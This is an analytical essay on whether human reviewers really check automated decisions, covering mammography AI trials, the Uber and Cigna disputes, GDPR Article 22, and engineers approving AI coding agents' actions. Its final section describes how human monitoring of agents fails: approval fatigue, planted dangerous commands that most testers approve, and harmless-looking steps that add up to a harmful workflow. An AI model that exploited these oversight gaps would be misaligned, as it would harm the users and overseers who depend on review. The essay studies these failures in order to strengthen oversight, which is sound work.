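MASAI compared two complete workflows. The AI group differed from the control group in the number of readers, the scores, the marks and the default recall of the riskiest 1%, so the trial cannot show how much each difference contributed. It had no group in which one radiologist worked without AI, which would have shown how much the scores and marks helped a single reader. It also had no group with AI alone, so it cannot show what Vaccaro and colleagues call human–AI synergy.

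Other trials have kept the radiologists' judgement separate from the AI's. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it. This prevents the AI from influencing the first readings but does not reduce their number.

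Lång and colleagues argue that the scores and marks did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, because the false positive rate did not change. This is weak evidence, because an unchanged average could hide more false alarms among high-risk examinations and fewer among low-risk ones, which is roughly the effect they hoped the scores would have. Also, a cancer missed because a radiologist trusted a low score too much would not raise the false positive rate. The interval cancer result is better evidence that any such bias did not outweigh the benefits, but it does not show how often radiologists corrected the software when it was wrong.

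The trial also took place at one Swedish reading centre, with one AI system, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced readers. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could lead radiologists to rely too much on the AI over time.

### Mammogram readers with wrong advice

Experiments that include deliberately wrong suggestions come closer to isolating how well radiologists check an AI, and their results are worse. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting the categories. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

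When the AI's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% for inexperienced readers, 25% for moderately experienced readers and 46% for very experienced readers. Confidence may partly explain the difference between the groups. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that inexperienced readers gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill a median rating of two.

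The main objection, as Sánchez points out, is that the experiment was unlike a clinic. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, they were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The figures also compare ratings made with right and wrong advice, so they do not show how the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms without advice. The experiment established that wrong advice can sway specialists, but it did not estimate how many errors this causes in routine screening.

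Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of an error more relevant to MASAI, in which the AI fails to flag a cancer. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors. But if the effect is real, a low score or a missing mark can mislead a reader as much as a wrong suggestion.

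In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Adding a second human reader is therefore not a simple remedy, because a radiologist who sees her colleague's conclusion before forming her own may be misled in much the same way.

### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

In colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight possible growths on the screen during the procedure. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it.

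Budzyń and colleagues examined how well doctors perform without AI after they have started using it. They studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres performed without AI, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced it and 648 in the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

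The study was observational, so something other than AI may explain the fall. Zhou notes that the two groups of patients differed and that it is unclear how the researchers selected the later group. The study also did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera. They search the bowel during withdrawal, so the time they take can strongly affect what they find. However, the later group contained more men, who were more likely to have adenomas. This difference should have raised the detection rate, which makes the fall harder to dismiss.

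The harm to patients is also uncertain. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed. In a published reply to letters about their study, Budzyń and colleagues call their work hypothesis-generating and ask for proper trials.

They also suggest that lost skill could distort trials of AI. If doctors who regularly use AI get worse without it, a control group without AI will look worse than it should, and the AI will look better. MASAI was open to this problem because the same radiologists read mammograms for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which. There is little sign that this happened, since the control group's detection rate of about 5 per 1,000 matched the rate the researchers gave for the existing screening programme. But the trial recruited for only 20 months, and a slower decline could take longer to appear.

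### Doctors with faulty advice from a language model

A mark on a scan shows a radiologist where to look, while a language model can offer a whole diagnosis with reasons. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. One group received the model's ordinary suggestions. The other group received suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors for three cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately.

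All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, so a course of that length does not make doctors immune to the problem. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the problem. Errors in half the cases are also more than a doctor would expect from a useful tool, and doctors cannot question or examine the patient in a written case.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians scored a median of 76% on difficult written cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the scores are out of date, but the gap between the model and the doctors using it is a more lasting concern. It resembles the losses Vaccaro and colleagues found when the AI was better than the person.

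Sánchez suggests that the difference from mammography is due to the effort that checking takes. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot in seconds, but a physician may have to redo most of the reasoning to check a diagnosis. No trial has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, a hospital cannot use MASAI as evidence that its doctors will catch a language model's mistakes.

### Keeping a reviewer able to review

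In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some loss of practice is acceptable, because a doctor who puts less effort into spotting growths may put more into exposing every part of the bowel wall. They consider the change unsafe when the hospital does not preserve the skills that people need if the AI is absent or misleading. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend similar sessions for trainees, along with structured tests of competence. The proposals are sensible, but neither letter offers a trial showing that they work.

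If radiologists practiced reading without AI on real patients, they would find 1.4 fewer cancers for every 1,000 women returned to standard double reading, at MASAI's rates. Practicing on old mammograms with known outcomes avoids this harm. A department could include cancers that its own AI had missed, since it most needs capable readers for those.

One radiologist's skill is hard to measure because each radiologist sees few cancers. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would encounter about 34 cancers at the rates in MASAI's control group. If her detection rate fell from 74% to 64%, she would find about 22 instead of 25, a difference that chance often produces. A department would have to pool results across readers and years, or use test sets with many more cancers. But readers are likely to do better on such a test than in their daily work, because the cancers are no longer rare.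 Adding a few old cases to the ordinary worklist would be more realistic but would take longer to produce enough results.

New radiologists need a different arrangement. In the MASAI trial, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone with AI, and Lång and colleagues expect that the qualification for this work will need revision. Nearly all of their radiologists had years of practice in breast imaging when the trial began. A trainee who learned mainly on the single-reader list would see about a thousand normal mammograms for every cancer. A clinic that adopts this division of labour therefore also has to decide where its future second readers will learn to recognise cancer.

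## Two disputes over whether a person really decided

The radiologists in MASAI overruled the software often enough to suggest that they were making the decisions themselves. Uber and the American health insurer Cigna had less evidence that their staff were doing so when people accused them of using staff to rubber-stamp a computer's conclusions. A Dutch appeal court ruled against Uber in 2023. The accusations against Cigna come from journalists and from patients who sued the company.

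### Uber's fraud checks and Article 22

Uber deactivated the accounts of four drivers in Britain and Portugal after accusing them of fraud. They sued in Amsterdam because a Dutch company owns the app. *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* (van Helden, 2021) describes two kinds of alleged fraud: posing as both passenger and driver to collect cancellation fees, and manipulating the app to pick out expensive rides before accepting them.

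By Uber's account, software called ERAF first applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of an operational risk team then investigated. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber's protocols required these employees to analyse facts beyond the software's information. Both had to agree before Uber deactivated an account.

The drivers relied on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. European regulators treat this as a general ban. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention,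 give their own view and contest the decision.

The ban covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) points out that many automated systems supplement human judgement and so appear to fall outside it. A company therefore has a reason to put a person at the end of an automated process, even if that person contributes nothing.

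The EU's data protection authorities foresaw this in guidelines finalised in 2018, which require more than symbolic involvement. *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the Uber rulings (Metikoš, 2023), explains that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines also expect the reviewer to consider all the relevant data, and this must happen before the decision takes effect. Someone who routinely applies the software's output does not meet this standard.

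Competence is the hardest of these to satisfy when the software is good. *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* (2018), a paper on interface design, warns that meaningful human input becomes very difficult if an organisation expects the system to outperform people. Bainbridge made much the same objection to having people monitor industrial automation. The paper adds that if a person requests a review afterwards, that review must also be meaningful, or the person can challenge its result on the same grounds.

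### What the appeal court found missing

In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's description of its process and found "meaningful human intervention". In April 2023, the Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, quotes the appeal court's finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". A member of the chambers had advised the drivers' lawyer.

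The appeal judges wanted evidence of what the staff had done. Uber had not explained how their work influenced the decisions, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them respond. Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a statement from the group that brought the case, quotes the court as saying that Uber had not made clear the qualifications and level of knowledge of the reviewers, who worked in Kraków. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the litigation, Uber also gave no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had contacted between a temporary block and a final decision.

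The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which the court thought made actual human intervention sufficiently plausible. An interview can also improve the decision, because a driver may explain an odd pattern of cancellations that software can only flag. But a finding that a person took part does not establish that Uber was right about the fraud. A review can count as human intervention in law without improving the decision, as with the recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

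The ruling also affected what Uber had to tell the drivers. For an automated decision, the Dutch court required Uber to disclose the factors involved and their relative weight, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. It accepted that companies have trade secrets, but held that these did not justify withholding everything. Because the court limited the right to this information to fully automated decisions, the driver who received an interview had a weaker claim to an explanation than the three who did not. Metikoš criticises this limit, since an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person finally makes. He prefers the approach of the Austrian regulator, which in 2020 granted a request for such information about a decision that was not fully automated.

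According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a court found in October 2023 that Uber had failed to comply with the decision the drivers won in April. The court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance.

### Suspending first and reviewing later

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after finding decisions made without human intervention, whereas the 2023 case concerned the quality of the human review. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that received the original complaint, the finding covers temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings.

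Uber plans to appeal. It says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Reuters). If the authority's view stands after the appeal, a careful review before permanent deactivation will not excuse an earlier automatic suspension. A suspended driver loses income immediately, even if someone later reads the file and restores the account.

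One of Uber's arguments against the size of the fine is that few drivers were affected. It deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. With so few cases, review would probably have taken little work, since one employee could have spent an hour on each and finished in just over three weeks.

Other decisions are too numerous for this kind of check. In a collective action, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* alleges that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. No court has accepted these allegations in that action, but the appeal court had already said in 2023 that Uber's pricing system, taken as a whole, considerably affects drivers because it determines their income ride by ride. Uber could not practically have someone investigate every fare before offering it, so if Article 22 covers such decisions,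 the company would have to rely on one of the exceptions or change how it sets pay.

### When a score is already the decision

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice considered a different way of dividing a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a person who was then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

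The German court that referred the case had reported that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The EU judges were concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation of the score. The lender could not give one either, because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

An agency therefore cannot rely on a loan officer somewhere else signing the refusal. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) goes further and argues that an organisation could comply with the human oversight duties in the EU's AI Act and still make an automated decision under Article 22. This seems to be the right reading of the two laws, because naming and training an overseer does not determine how much that person contributes to a particular decision.

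The court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Near-total agreement between scores and decisions is relevant evidence of strong reliance, but a lender who reviews each file carefully might also agree with an accurate score almost every time. Override rates are ambiguous for the same reason.

### The UK's new rule

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lifted the general ban, so an organisation may now make a significant decision by solely automated means if it informs the person, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention if they ask for it. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

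Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about which cases qualify.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) discusses review systems that warn the reviewer only when the model is uncertain. The warning may prompt the reviewer to think carefully about those cases, but they may approve the rest without much thought, including any where the model is confident and wrong. It is unclear whether a decision made without a warning has meaningful human involvement just because a person could have stopped it.

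The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, gives a more detailed test in its guidance on AI and data protection, which it first wrote before the Act. Reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. They should weigh up the recommendation and consider all the available input data and other relevant factors. This is close to the EU test, so an employer operating in both places could reasonably design one process to satisfy both.

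Uber might still have lost under the new law, because three of the drivers had no chance to give their side before or after losing their accounts, and a company that relies on the UK's permission to automate such decisions must give people that chance. But a British company can now openly use an automated process with a proper appeal, where it might previously have added a token reviewer to avoid the ban.

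### Cigna's batches of denials

The Cigna dispute concerns far more decisions. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) described a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna covers the test or treatment. If it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor, who can deny it along with many others.

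The reporters had internal documents showing that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told them it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials. This evidence comes from press reporting, not a court's finding.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It described PxDx as a simple code-matching tool that does not use AI and speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures. It also pointed out that the check happens after treatment and so does not deny anyone care. That answers the charge that PxDx prevents treatment, but patients can still receive bills that the insurer has refused to pay. Whether the software counts as AI also matters little to whether a doctor reviewed the claim.

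Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. They allege that their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and that Cigna let software decide instead. Cigna denied wrongdoing and questioned whether PxDx had processed the plaintiffs' insurance claims at all. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of the legal claims and allowed others to proceed. At that stage, a judge assumes the factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling did not establish how Cigna's doctors worked or whether they had wrongly denied anyone coverage.

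California's legislature acted before the court ruled. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting AI, an algorithm or "other software tool" deny care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or other qualified professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The wording is broad enough that an insurer cannot avoid the law by arguing that its code-matching software is not AI. The law also covers reviews done after treatment.

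The bill specifies what the reviewer must consider but sets no minimum time for each review. That is sensible because a fixed time would be too long for some claims and too short for others, though inspectors will find it harder to check what a reviewer considered than to check a timestamp. The bill also won't cover many large employers' self-funded health plans, which federal law exempts from state insurance rules.

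### What 1.2 seconds can and cannot prove

Reviewing 1,000 cases takes 20 minutes at 1.2 seconds each and about 83 hours at five minutes each, which is more than ten people can do in an eight-hour day. The 300,000 denials in the Cigna documents would take 100 hours at the faster speed and 25,000 hours at the slower one. Five-minute reviews would have required about 70 doctors working full time for the two months.

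The 1.2-second average, if accurate, is strong evidence that doctors did not consider most patients individually. It does not show how long a doctor spent on any particular case. A doctor who took 20 minutes over 1,000 claims could have read four of them for five minutes each and signed the other 996 without looking at them, but could not have read all 1,000 files in that time.

It is weaker evidence that the denials were wrong. If Cigna's payment rules were sound and the codes were accurate, software could apply the rules correctly without a doctor. The useful human judgement would then have come earlier, when somebody chose which diagnoses justify each test. Checking those rules is systemic oversight, which can be worthwhile but does not fulfil a promise that a doctor will look at each patient's case.

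Many claims may also need less than five minutes. If 900 of the 1,000 mismatches are clerical, staff could return them to the clinic for a corrected code without ruling on medical necessity. At five minutes each, the remaining 100 would take a doctor a little over eight hours. MASAI similarly concentrated radiologists' time on the riskiest mammograms. Sorting claims this way would be safe only if the insurer regularly checked the clerical group for cases that needed a doctor.

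### Why a low override rate proves little

The guidance that Green found treats frequent agreement with a system as a sign of automation. A person who never disagrees may not be checking, but a careful person who reviews an accurate system will also rarely disagree.

Two invented examples show how misleading the rate can be. In the first, a system makes errors in 1% of 10,000 cases. A careful reviewer catches 80% of the errors and wrongly overturns 0.5% of the correct outputs. In the second, a system makes errors in 10% of cases. An inattentive reviewer catches 10% of the errors and wrongly overturns 0.3% of the correct outputs.

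| | Careful reviewer, accurate system | Inattentive reviewer, poor system |
|---|---|---|
| System errors | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors caught | 80 | 100 |
| Correct outputs overturned | 50 | 27 |
| Total overrides | 130 | 127 |
| Errors left after review | 70 | 927 |

Both reviewers override about 1.3% of outputs, but the second leaves 13 times as many errors as the first. A regulator that set a minimum override rate of 5% would fail both. The careful reviewer could pass only by overturning hundreds of correct decisions.

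The override rate can still help an organisation decide when to investigate. If separate testing shows that its system errs in 10% of cases, an override rate of 1.3% means reviewers are missing at least 87% of the errors. A sudden fall after a software update could mean that the system has improved or that staff have stopped checking its output. A rate of exactly zero over thousands of difficult cases would strongly suggest that staff aren't reviewing them properly.

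### Records that would settle the question

The most direct test is to add deliberate errors to the workload, in cases where the organisation already knows the correct answer. Of 100 such errors, the careful reviewer would catch about 80 and the inattentive one about 10, a difference far too large to be chance. Uber could have tested its risk team with fraud flags on drivers it knew to be innocent.

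The seeded errors in such a test need to resemble the system's real mistakes, because reviewers will easily catch obvious ones. They should also be about as rare as real mistakes. The organisation has to remove the planted cases before they affect anyone, and should include some unusual but correct outputs to find out whether the reviewer simply objects to anything strange.

An organisation can also ask a second reviewer to examine a random sample of accepted outputs without seeing the first reviewer's conclusions. In the examples above, a sample of 200 would contain about 18 errors from the poor system and probably none or one from the accurate system. Reviewing the sample at five minutes per case would take about 17 hours, compared with more than 800 hours for all 10,000 cases. The sample check works only if the second reviewer is better at recognising errors than the first, or at least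 has more time.

Review times are most useful case by case. A log should record when the reviewer opened the file, which documents they looked at and when they decided. A decision made before the file was opened is almost conclusive evidence of token review. Long times are less informative, because a reviewer may leave a file open over lunch. An auditor can learn more by checking whether reviewers spend longer on complicated cases than on simple ones, although experienced reviewers may recognise some problems quickly.

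Appeals provide evidence from people with a strong reason to find mistakes, but these people are not a random sample. According to the ProPublica investigation, Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. Suppose an insurer denies claims from 10,000 people, 500 of them appeal, and 400 win. The reversal rate on appeal is 80%, but the insurer has reversed only 4% of all denials. These figures don't show how many of the other 9,500 denials were wrong, because some patients will have accepted a correct denial and others will have given up on a valid claim.

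A successful appeal also does not always show that the first reviewer was careless, since the patient may have supplied a missing document. An organisation therefore needs to record why it reversed each decision. If most reversals are based on information that was already in the file, the reviewers are probably not reading the files. Appeals reveal almost nothing about wrongful approvals, because people rarely challenge a decision in their favour.

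*Unequal Uncertainty* recommends that logs for legally significant decisions include how uncertain the model was, whether the system warned the reviewer, and whether and why the reviewer agreed. Because reviewers must give reasons either way, they cannot avoid paperwork by accepting a doubtful output. Written reasons are easy to copy and paste, so they work best alongside the other records. Even a simple list of flagged drivers whom Uber's risk team had cleared, with the facts that changed the team's mind, would have been better evidence than a description of the protocol.

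## Software engineers approving the work of AI agents

A software engineer who uses an AI coding agent has to oversee a whole sequence of actions, whereas the reviewers at Uber and Cigna each had a finished conclusion to accept or reject. She describes the change she wants, and the agent reads files, edits code, runs commands and tests the result, choosing each step as it goes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

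### Four points at which to check

An engineer can check this work at four points, which differ in what she sees and what she can still reverse.

| Point of review | What the engineer sees | What she can still stop or undo |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | A summary of the intended approach | Everything, because the agent has not started |
| Approving each action | Usually one command, or the lines an edit would change | That action, and earlier ones if they are reversible |
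| Monitoring a run | A stream of actions and results | Later actions, but perhaps not the one she has just noticed |
| Reviewing finished code | The changed lines and any test results | The change to the code, but not everything the agent did while writing it |

Engineers can usually restore a file that an agent has edited badly, because version control stores earlier versions. They cannot undo the sending of an email or the leaking of a password, and neither action would appear in the finished code.

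Requiring approval for each action gives engineers a chance to prevent harm, but the request may not show them what the action will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval requests in commercial tools show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

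Even a clear description of an action may not be enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed may lie outside the action. Deleting a backup is harmless if the original is intact, but not if the agent overwrote the original an hour earlier. An engineer who sees one command at a time has to remember the earlier ones to notice the problem.

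An AI agent's plan gives the engineer more context but leaves out most of the commands the agent will run. Reviewing the plan therefore helps her catch a misunderstood task, but she can easily miss a dangerous step.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission to act but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them, a habit often called approval fatigue. Like a low override rate, a high approval rate doesn't prove that people check carelessly, because most of the requests may have been safe. People may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't prove that they check plans more carefully.

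In a more direct test, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

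These results are strong evidence that people can approve an obvious danger without noticing it, but weaker evidence of how often this happens at work. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and those who reached 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic also published the study to support a product change that replaced most of these requests with automatic checks. Even testers who had seen few requests missed about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue cannot be the whole explanation.

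### Have experienced users become careless?

People who have used Claude Code for longer approve fewer actions individually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

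Anthropic's preferred interpretation of the figures is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise takes them to mean that oversight changes form rather than disappears. Another possible interpretation is that experience makes people careless.

The data cannot settle this question. They cover interactive use of one company's product by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the results in February, a user had to average about five a day, and such heavy users may have differed from other people from the start. New users also began with manual approval because it was the default, so some of the change may be people discovering the settings. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because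 they attempt harder tasks.

In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user had received enough help to continue alone. Anthropic had its own model sort these reasons, and privacy rules prevented staff from checking the underlying conversations by hand. But if the categories are roughly right, many interruptions have little to do with preventing harm.

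Independent evidence for the second reading comes from a survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026). In the survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The usual reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task, chosen a poor approach or changed more than they had asked. Only 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

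Other answers fit the first reading better. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy made up for it by checking the remaining approval requests more closely or using more safeguards. These developers tended to approve actions without close review more often. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often people used agents and how long they had used them.

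Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as the rest to often approve some type of action without close review (61% versus 67%). The survey relied on developers' own accounts of their habits, and its sample was not meant to represent all developers. It also did not test whether those who granted the agent more autonomy watched it more closely.

Both readings therefore seem partly right. Experienced users appear to watch their agents, but mainly to keep the work on course, and there is little evidence that watching protects them from a destructive command. The median turn in Anthropic's February data lasted about 45 seconds, so an engineer may have only seconds to react to each action when a turn contains several. The longest turns lasted more than 45 minutes, long enough for her to lose focus or leave her desk. A better test of whether watching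 protects users would plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions in monitored runs and count how many people stopped them in time.

### A company that doubled its output

Agents also create more finished code for colleagues to check. Developers usually submit their work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that others can review before somebody merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

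The company reached the target in ten months. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute a smaller increase, of about 46%, to AI use, but they are cautious about its size because developers chose when and how much to use the tools. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

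Reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which rose across the company to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
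| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The percentages understate the growth in unreviewed pull requests because the total also grew, to about 310 for every 100 before the mandate. At these rates, the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The number with a written comment rose from about 39 to 65, so people did more substantive review in total, but it covered a much smaller share of pull requests. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment.

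Reviewers did not approve AI-written work without scrutiny. After the mandate, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. Even an approval without comments does not prove that nobody read the code. To cope, the company let more work bypass human reviewers and began approving some pull requests automatically.

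*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found fewer human comments per thousand lines of code across 224 organisations. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories, although maintainers may have read some without leaving a record. By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that merging without review was rare in the typical project. The last two results may be compatible, because the latter gives every project equal weight, while a few very active projects can dominate a count of all pull requests.

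### Why a flat revert rate is weak evidence

A revert undoes an earlier change, often because that change caused a problem. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. For several reasons, this may not mean that quality was maintained despite the loss of human review.

The share of pull requests that are reverts can fall while the number of reverts rises. The researchers estimate that developers at April 2026 levels of AI use produced 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts. A team that used to submit 1,000 pull requests, including 20 reverts, would now submit 1,800, including 28 reverts. The share would fall from 2% to about 1.6%, but the team would have to undo 40% more changes.

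A revert also requires somebody to notice the fault. If fewer people read the code, some faults will go unnoticed until a customer complains or another engineer tries to build on the code, which could be after the study ends. Code that works but is hard to maintain may never lead to a revert.

Engineers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Pull requests that fixed bugs rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, but the researchers could not tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code. Developers submitted more fixes soon after merging AI-written work, but they also submitted almost as many extra new features, so there was no clear sign of unusual repair work.

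The merge rate is no better as a measure of quality. He and colleagues call it essentially flat, although the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. More importantly, pull requests could now be merged with less human scrutiny, so the earlier and later rates are not quite comparable. The researchers conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, and these figures support no stronger conclusion.

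### Two hundred approvals, two of which matter

If an engineer's agent asks for 200 approvals a day and she spends five seconds on each, reviewing them takes her about 17 minutes. If two of the 200 would cause serious, irreversible harm, she faces ten dangerous requests in a five-day week. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 17% of dangerous requests among the first 50 and 5% after that. At those rates, she would catch 8% on average, or about one of the ten.

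Now suppose the agent asks only before irreversible actions, and there are ten of these a day, including the two dangerous ones. In the same 17 minutes, she can spend 100 seconds on each. If that lets her catch 80% of the dangerous actions, she stops eight a week instead of one. Giving all 200 requests the same attention would take more than five and a half hours a day.

The 80% is an assumption and may be optimistic. If she catches only 17%, like a tester early in a session, she stops fewer than two a week. Selective review also depends on identifying the irreversible actions correctly. It does better than reviewing everything when the share of dangerous actions that reach her, times the share of those she catches, exceeds the share she would catch by reviewing everything. Here, she would still do better with the short list at either catch rate even if a fifth of the dangerous actions never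 reached her.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly argues for treating a reviewer's attention as a limited budget, based on modelling rather than experiments with people. Irreversible actions may be rare enough for this to work. In Anthropic's February study, 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents using its models appeared irreversible, though that classification also came from the company's own model.

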